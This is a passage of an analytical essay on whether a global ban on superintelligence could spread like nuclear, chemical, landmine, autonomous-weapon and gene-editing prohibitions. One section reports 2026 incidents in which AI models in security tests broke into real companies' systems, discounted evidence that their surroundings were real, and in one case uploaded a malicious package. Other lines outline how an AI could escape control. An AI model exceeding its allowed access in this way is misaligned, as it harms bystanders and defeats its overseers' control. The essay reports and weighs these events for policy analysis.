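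Norwegian People's Aid points out that after nine years the nuclear ban treaty has followed much the same path as the Biological Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty at that age, though with fewer members. More governments may well join. But the United States and the Soviet Union backed those two treaties from the start, while no nuclear-armed state supports the ban treaty.

Norwegian People's Aid counts 42 states whose defence depends on nuclear weapons: the nine that own them and 33 "umbrella states" that rely on an ally's. None of the 42 has signed or joined the ban treaty, compared with 101 of the other 155 states, or about 65 percent. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) notes the absence of the nuclear powers, the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

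A state can have a defence treaty with the United States and still join the ban. The Philippines and Thailand have done so, but neither bases its defence on American nuclear weapons. Sweden voted for the ban treaty in 2017 but decided in 2019 not to sign it. It joined NATO in 2024, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and now votes against the treaty at the UN. Sweden turned away from the nuclear ban as the danger from Russia grew, as Finland and Poland did from the landmine ban.

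More than a third of states have joined the nuclear ban treaty, but none of them would have to disarm. Finnemore and Sikkink never said that a third would be enough, and their second hypothesis, that critical states must be among the adopters, explains the result better than the number alone.

### Stigma, money and warheads

Supporters expect the treaty to work indirectly. They argue that it closes a "legal gap", since the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not outlaw nuclear weapons for everyone, and that it can make governments rely less on these weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*. In The Astana Times' *UN Nuclear Ban Treaty Gets Majority of States on Board*, Melissa Parke, director of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, calls the states that still endorse nuclear arsenals a shrinking minority. *1st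 Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the members' first review conference, in December 2026, condemned "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence".

Campaigners also point to investors. The Dutch pension fund ABP, one of the largest in the world, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons. This is a sign of stigma in a country that relies on NATO's nuclear weapons and whose government rejects the treaty. But Norway's sovereign wealth fund had started excluding such companies more than a decade earlier, so the treaty cannot be the only cause of divestment. Divestment also does little harm to the companies while governments keep ordering weapons.

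The treaty has had no visible effect on arsenals so far. Norwegian People's Aid estimates that the number of warheads available for use rose from 9,272 in 2017, the year states adopted the treaty, to 9,745 at the start of 2026. China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all added warheads in 2025, and France announced an increase in March 2026. Some umbrella states observed the treaty members' first two meetings, but none of the 31 that oppose the treaty came to the third, in 2025. Russia's war in Ukraine probably explains most of this. The increase might have been larger without the treaty, but nobody has shown that it would have been.

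Opponents reply that the ban divides states and could undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty, an argument that NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* summarises. There is little evidence for this either. The first of the three failed reviews was in 2015, two years before the ban treaty existed. IPS (2026) reports that delegates at the 2026 conference rarely acknowledged the ban, which suggests that it has neither shamed the nuclear powers nor seriously disrupted the older treaty.

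A criticism that is harder to answer is that protesters and pension funds can put pressure on democracies but have little influence over Russia, China or North Korea. A stigma that worked only in open societies would disarm only one side. American opponents of a superintelligence ban have the same worry about China.

The treaty has practical value for its members. The review conference agreed on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, though it postponed a decision on a trust fund, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). A superintelligence ban would offer no such benefit, because it is meant to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened.

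### From using to building

The United States could accept a taboo on using nuclear weapons because it kept its arsenal. A warhead can deter an attack for decades without being used, so leaders lost little power by giving up an option they hoped never to need. Scher and colleagues imagine a similar norm against use as a first step, a promise not to begin AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Washington and Beijing might accept it for similar reasons, but both could go on building more capable systems. If Miotti is right that nobody could control superintelligence, a norm against using it would come too late to help.

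A ban on developing superintelligence has more in common with the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons, because no government would have to dismantle a system it already has. This is the most encouraging nuclear comparison, since most countries have kept their promise not to build the bomb. But the great powers that enforced that promise had exempted themselves from it, and they could offer protection to the states that made it. Under a superintelligence ban, the United States and China would have to accept the restriction themselves, and neither has a stronger ally to protect it. Each would need inspections good enough to replace the protection that the United States gave Japan and West Germany.

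The Non-Proliferation Treaty also lets members come very close to building a weapon. Japan enriches uranium and owns tonnes of plutonium, all under inspection, and could probably build a bomb fairly quickly. An equally permissive ban on superintelligence would let the leading companies finish building it soon after a government changed its mind. MIRI's draft is stricter than the nuclear rules, which makes it harder to accept.

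A ban would be much harder to achieve after one country had built a superintelligence that it believed it controlled, because campaigners would be asking that country to give up the most powerful technology in the world. South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them, and it did so as the Cold War and apartheid were ending and the threats it had feared were disappearing.

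## Whether superintelligence has the features of things that have been banned

South Africa gave up its bombs once it no longer needed them, and in most of the cases so far the result has depended on what states stood to lose. Some norm researchers look instead at the prohibition itself, and think some rules spread more easily than others because people understand them quickly and find them hard to argue against. Drawing on earlier research, Finnemore and Sikkink say a rule does better if it is clear and specific, is presented as good for people everywhere, and resembles a norm that people already accept. It also helps if the rule protects innocent people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to injury is short.

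Richard Price doubts that such features explain much. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), he argues that gas is no more terrible than many weapons armies still use. Gas caused only about 1 percent of military deaths in the First World War. He attributes the taboo to its history instead. In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to fire shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, when no army had such shells in service. In April 1915, Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres and argued that the declaration covered only shells. But the declaration, like the much older rule against poison, had given critics a standard to appeal to, and in 1925 governments agreed to ban the use of gas in war altogether.

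If Price is right, the list of features is partly hindsight. Once governments have banned a weapon, people come to see it as uniquely horrible, and the horror then seems like the reason for the ban. This is encouraging for supporters of a superintelligence ban, who also want governments to renounce something nobody has built. But governments broke the 1899 promise as soon as gas became useful, and they took ten years to replace it. If Miotti is right about superintelligence, one such lapse would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

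### A rule that people can recognise

A soldier can usually tell whether a device is an anti-personnel mine. It is much harder to tell whether an AI system is superintelligent.

Sanders and Casar first defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released its Astra model the day they announced the bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning, so the ban might have covered Astra.

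The two lawmakers had narrowed the definition by the time they introduced the bill on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the definition as covering a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Stan adds that the system must do so in most domains or tasks. This is an improvement, but somebody still has to decide which tasks count. Current models outperform nearly everyone at some tasks and make odd mistakes at others, so whether a system is covered could depend on who chooses the tasks.

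In November the libertarian magazine Reason criticised a different part of the bill. Besides superintelligence, the bill would outlaw developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with one of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the ability to deceive humans and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason thinks the bill would cover AI already in use because its sponsors said, when they announced it, that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is also a listed trait.

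The sponsors could reply that a ban has to cover the steps leading to superintelligence, because a law that waited for the finished system would come too late. That is reasonable, but the bill would then ask the United States to give up AI it already has as well as AI it might build later. It would also leave prosecutors with difficult judgements. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research is anyone's guess, and the penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

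A limit on training compute avoids most of these judgements, since a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before starting it. The Sanders–Casar pause sets the limit at 10²⁵ operations, and MIRI's draft sets it at 10²⁴. According to Congress Docket, S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, defines superintelligence by what it can do but "advanced" AI by its training compute, with the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The highest of these thresholds is a hundred times the lowest, which suggests that nobody knows at what level of compute the danger begins.

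Compute limits also become outdated. *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper (Barnett 2026), cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. A system that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in about two years at the lowest rate, or in under seven months at the highest. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it run for longer on each problem, which a limit on training does not count. Barnett proposes lowering the limit over time and restricting research that makes training more efficient.

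A compute limit might work as regulation, but it would make a strange taboo. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that armies find it easier to agree on "no gas" than on "some gas", because once any gas is allowed, they can argue about how much, where and when. A compute limit is a "some gas" rule, and officials would have to revise it regularly. Few people will feel disgust at a training run because it used 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Campaigners therefore probably need both "no superintelligence" as a norm the public understands and a compute limit that inspectors can enforce. Governments might endorse the norm but never agree on the limit.

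### Harm that nobody has suffered yet

States have occasionally banned a weapon before it had many victims. In 1995 they prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently, although no army had used them on a large scale. The danger was easy to understand without a theory, because a soldier would point the laser at someone's eyes and blind them. The path from a training run to human extinction has more steps. The system would have to become far more capable than people, acquire aims its developers did not intend, escape their control, and then find a way to kill or disempower everyone.

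Landmines mostly hurt people other than the soldiers who laid them, which made it easy to see who was responsible and who was innocent. A superintelligence that nobody could control would kill its developers along with everyone else. This gives governments a selfish reason to stop, which the landmine campaign could rarely offer, but it weakens the moral case that Keck and Sikkink describe. Developers are harder to condemn for endangering innocent people when they sincerely believe the technology is safe and are risking their own lives too.

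The closest thing to visible evidence so far is a series of break-ins by AI models in 2026. Anthropic described four of them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). A misconfiguration had given Claude models internet access during security tests, and they entered real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

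The companies whose systems the models entered in these incidents were bystanders, which gives campaigners one of the features they need. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms against smoking suddenly strengthened when people learned what second-hand smoke did to others. The break-ins could similarly change the debate about AI by showing that outsiders bear some of the risk of a laboratory's tests.

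But the incidents caused no known bodily harm, and the most obvious remedy is to isolate tests from the internet properly. The incidents are better evidence for the testing rules that governments endorsed in the autumn than for a ban. Supporters of a ban have to argue that the same recklessness in a much more capable system would be fatal. That may be true, but their argument then depends on the long causal chain again.

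### What a ban could attach to

Campaigners can partly choose which existing norm to connect with their own. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little progress while people called the practice "female circumcision", since many societies value male circumcision. They did much better after renaming it and presenting it as violence against women.

Sanders and Casar link superintelligence to weapons of mass destruction by comparing the prison sentences they propose to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison helps explain why the law should forbid building the technology as well as using it. But great powers have kept nuclear weapons for eighty years and consider themselves safer for it, so a government could equally conclude that it needs its own superintelligence. Biological weapons are a better parallel, because an epidemic could harm whoever released it, just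 as a superintelligence could harm whoever built it.

Casar also appeals to ordinary product safety. He told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk, Roll Call reports. Most people would accept that principle, but it supports licensing rather than a permanent ban. Drug regulators, for example, stop a company from selling a drug only until it has shown that the drug is safe.

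International law offers a third possibility, which campaigners have used less. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. If building superintelligence endangers everyone, a government that permits it at home arguably wrongs every other country. This argument would supply the missing judgement that development is improper, not just unwise. A government that considered the danger speculative would deny that it was knowingly allowing such acts.

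Opponents can also choose what the word is associated with. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If his new name for AI catches on, Americans will connect the word with medicine and national success, which is roughly the problem the word "circumcision" caused.

The ban does best on universal claims. It would apply to every country equally, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its supporters say it would protect all people everywhere. But its opponents can make universal claims too. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research by John Boli and George Thomas that identifies five principles central to world culture, including universalism and rational progress. A permanent ban on a technology that might cure diseases conflicts with the principle of rational progress, which may be why Casar stresses that his bill would leave room for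 medical breakthroughs.

### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack, are a militarily useful form of AI that campaigners have already tried to ban on humanitarian grounds. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, and some of its founders had worked on the landmine ban. The campaign argued that machines could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers and that nobody would be accountable when a machine killed the wrong person.

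Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two political scientists who support regulation, think the campaign against autonomous weapons copied its predecessors too closely. *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021) compares it with the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. Those weapons were recognisable objects, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, often through software, so there is no single device to photograph or put on a list. Rosert and Sauer therefore propose requiring human control over the use of force instead of prohibiting a category of weapon.

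In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Rosert and Sauer also criticise the campaign's main argument, which concerns civilians, because it depends on the current state of technology. If machines became better than soldiers at recognising civilians, the argument would favour using them. Rosert and Sauer prefer to argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates that person's dignity, an objection that would hold however accurate the machine was.

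Both criticisms apply to superintelligence. Intelligence comes in degrees and, like autonomy, is not a recognisable object. The campaign's main argument, that nobody could control such a system, also depends on the state of technology. A government that came to trust its own control methods would think the reason for the ban had gone. The Future of Life Institute's Statement even makes scientific consensus on safety one of its conditions for lifting the prohibition. An argument from dignity might be more durable, for example that no company has the right to replace humanity as the most capable species without asking. But it would appeal less to generals and finance ministers than the claim that they would lose control.

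Vague categories also let governments support a ban without giving anything up. In 2018 China said it favoured banning the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover only weapons that nobody could switch off once started and that kept learning beyond human expectations. No army would want such a weapon. A government could likewise join a ban on "uncontrollable" superintelligence while insisting that its own would be controllable.

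Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the same convention whose consensus rule had blocked a landmine ban. More than 120 states now say they support a binding treaty. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for one by 2026, but governments had not started formal negotiations when that year began. Their experts were due only to agree on elements of a possible instrument, which governments could then use as a basis for negotiation, and to report to a review conference in November 2026. In November 2025, 156 states backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee urging the experts to finish. The United States and Russia were among the five that voted against it.

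Russia and Ukraine have both fielded drones that can steer themselves to a target after jamming cuts the link to their operator. This removes much of the advantage of acting early, because the technology now has users who depend on it. The failure of more than a decade of campaigning to produce a treaty on autonomous weapons is discouraging for a superintelligence ban, because these weapons are easier to explain than superintelligence, kill people more directly, and would be a smaller sacrifice to give up than the lead in AI.

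### Cloning and gene-edited babies

Restraint has worked better in human reproduction. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. By November the members of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, had declared that nobody should be allowed to clone human beings, and in January 1998 European states opened for signature a binding protocol against human cloning. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, even in countries such as the United States that have no national law against it.

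A worldwide treaty was harder to achieve. France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning at the United Nations in 2001, and almost every government agreed that such cloning was wrong. But some states, including the United States, also wanted to prohibit cloning embryos for medical research. The negotiations failed over this wider ban, and in 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which 34 states voted against. Supporters of a superintelligence ban who want to include precursor traits face a similar danger, because each useful technology they add gives more governments a reason to refuse.

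The norm against heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants can inherit, has been violated. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020) that 75 of the 106 countries they surveyed prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it.

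The Chinese reaction is the most encouraging part of this story for the campaigners. A scientist in China got ahead of the rest of the world in a powerful technology, and the government punished him instead of celebrating him. It evidently cared about foreign opinion and the revulsion of its own scientists. The violation also seems to have strengthened the norm. Tannenwald hopes a violation of the nuclear taboo would do the same.

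However, states gave up very little. The twins' father had HIV, but doctors could already prevent him from passing it on by washing his sperm. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have healthy children by screening embryos, and only a small number would need editing. Reproductive cloning has even fewer medical uses. Neither technology was likely to give a country much advantage over its rivals. A government that hoped to breed cleverer citizens would have to wait some twenty years for them to grow up, which would leave other countries plenty of time to respond.

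The restraint may weaken if the expected benefit grows. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to research whether heritable editing could prevent disease safely. Companies investing in AI already expect far larger returns, and governments also expect military benefits. Cloning and gene editing show that scientists and states can renounce a civilian technology quickly and that China will enforce such a norm, but they provide little evidence about what happens when the technology is worth a great deal.

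### The pace of AI and the pace of norms

Baronchelli (2023), in *Shaping New Norms for AI*, argues that AI develops much faster than societies usually form norms. Women's suffrage, for example, took more than eighty years to reach its tipping point. The gap has grown since Baronchelli wrote. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of the tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Length here is the time a skilled person would need, and a model counts as able to complete a task if it succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly software tasks.

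Campaigners can reply that suffrage is the wrong comparison. The landmine ban took about five years, and Finnemore and Sikkink attribute the general speeding up of norms partly to international organisations, which give campaigners more places to press their case. This is a good answer to the claim that norms need generations, but AI could advance a long way even in the fourteen months between Canada's invitation and the signing of the landmine treaty. METR finds that public models can handle tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend held, that length would double almost four times in fourteen months, to about 400 hours, or ten working weeks.

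The length of software tasks does not directly measure danger, and nobody knows what task length would correspond to superintelligence. The trend could also slow. The important question for a ban is whether governments could still enforce one by the time they wanted it, which is the subject of Barnett's August 2026 paper. The paper assumes a system much like MIRI's draft agreement and examines what could make it unworkable.

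Barnett sorts the possible causes into four groups. Governments could lose track of AI chips as smuggling and ordinary sales spread them around the world. Training limits could stop working because algorithms improve or because developers learn to train one model across many small sites that inspectors do not watch. Somebody could build a catastrophically dangerous model, which for Barnett includes any model that could greatly speed up the development of a more dangerous successor. Finally, restraint could become politically impossible, for example if economies came to depend on AI or if the United States and China went to war.

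Once a dangerous model exists, controlling it is far harder than preventing its training would have been. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are difficult to hide, but a few are enough to run it. The files of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary portable drive. Training also creates many copies, and even a government that deleted every copy could not prove to its rivals that it had. South Africa could let inspectors verify that it had dismantled its nuclear bombs, but inspectors have no equivalent way to verify that a model has been deleted.

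Barnett also rates how easily governments could reverse each development. The political developments that a norm might influence are mostly reversible, since a state that refuses inspections or is unwilling to punish violations can change its mind. The technical ones are mostly difficult or almost impossible to reverse, because governments cannot erase knowledge of a better algorithm. These ratings are Barnett's judgements, and MIRI has long argued for acting early. But if the ratings are roughly right, a late cascade could persuade every government to support a ban and still fail, because governments would no longer have the means to enforce it.

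Barnett admits that nobody can say when that would happen. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and developers cannot predict exactly what a model will be able to do before they train it. The paper therefore recommends steps that cost relatively little now, including tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated in a few places and developing ways to monitor their use. Governments could take these steps without agreeing that superintelligence is wrong, and the steps would give a slow norm more time to spread.

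A shock could also speed up a ban. Finnemore and Sikkink note that wars and depressions make governments look for new ideas, and Sanders has warned that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to warn each other of nuclear accidents. Even the Soviet Union, which had at first concealed the accident, signed it.

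But Chernobyl led mostly to rules on safety and notification. Italy voted against nuclear power the following year, but most countries that had reactors kept them. An AI disaster might also lead to better testing instead of a ban. To lead to a ban, it would have to frighten the US and Chinese governments while leaving them able to act. If the disaster involved a dangerous model whose files had already leaked, governments would have the political will for a ban just as Barnett expects enforcement to become almost impossible.
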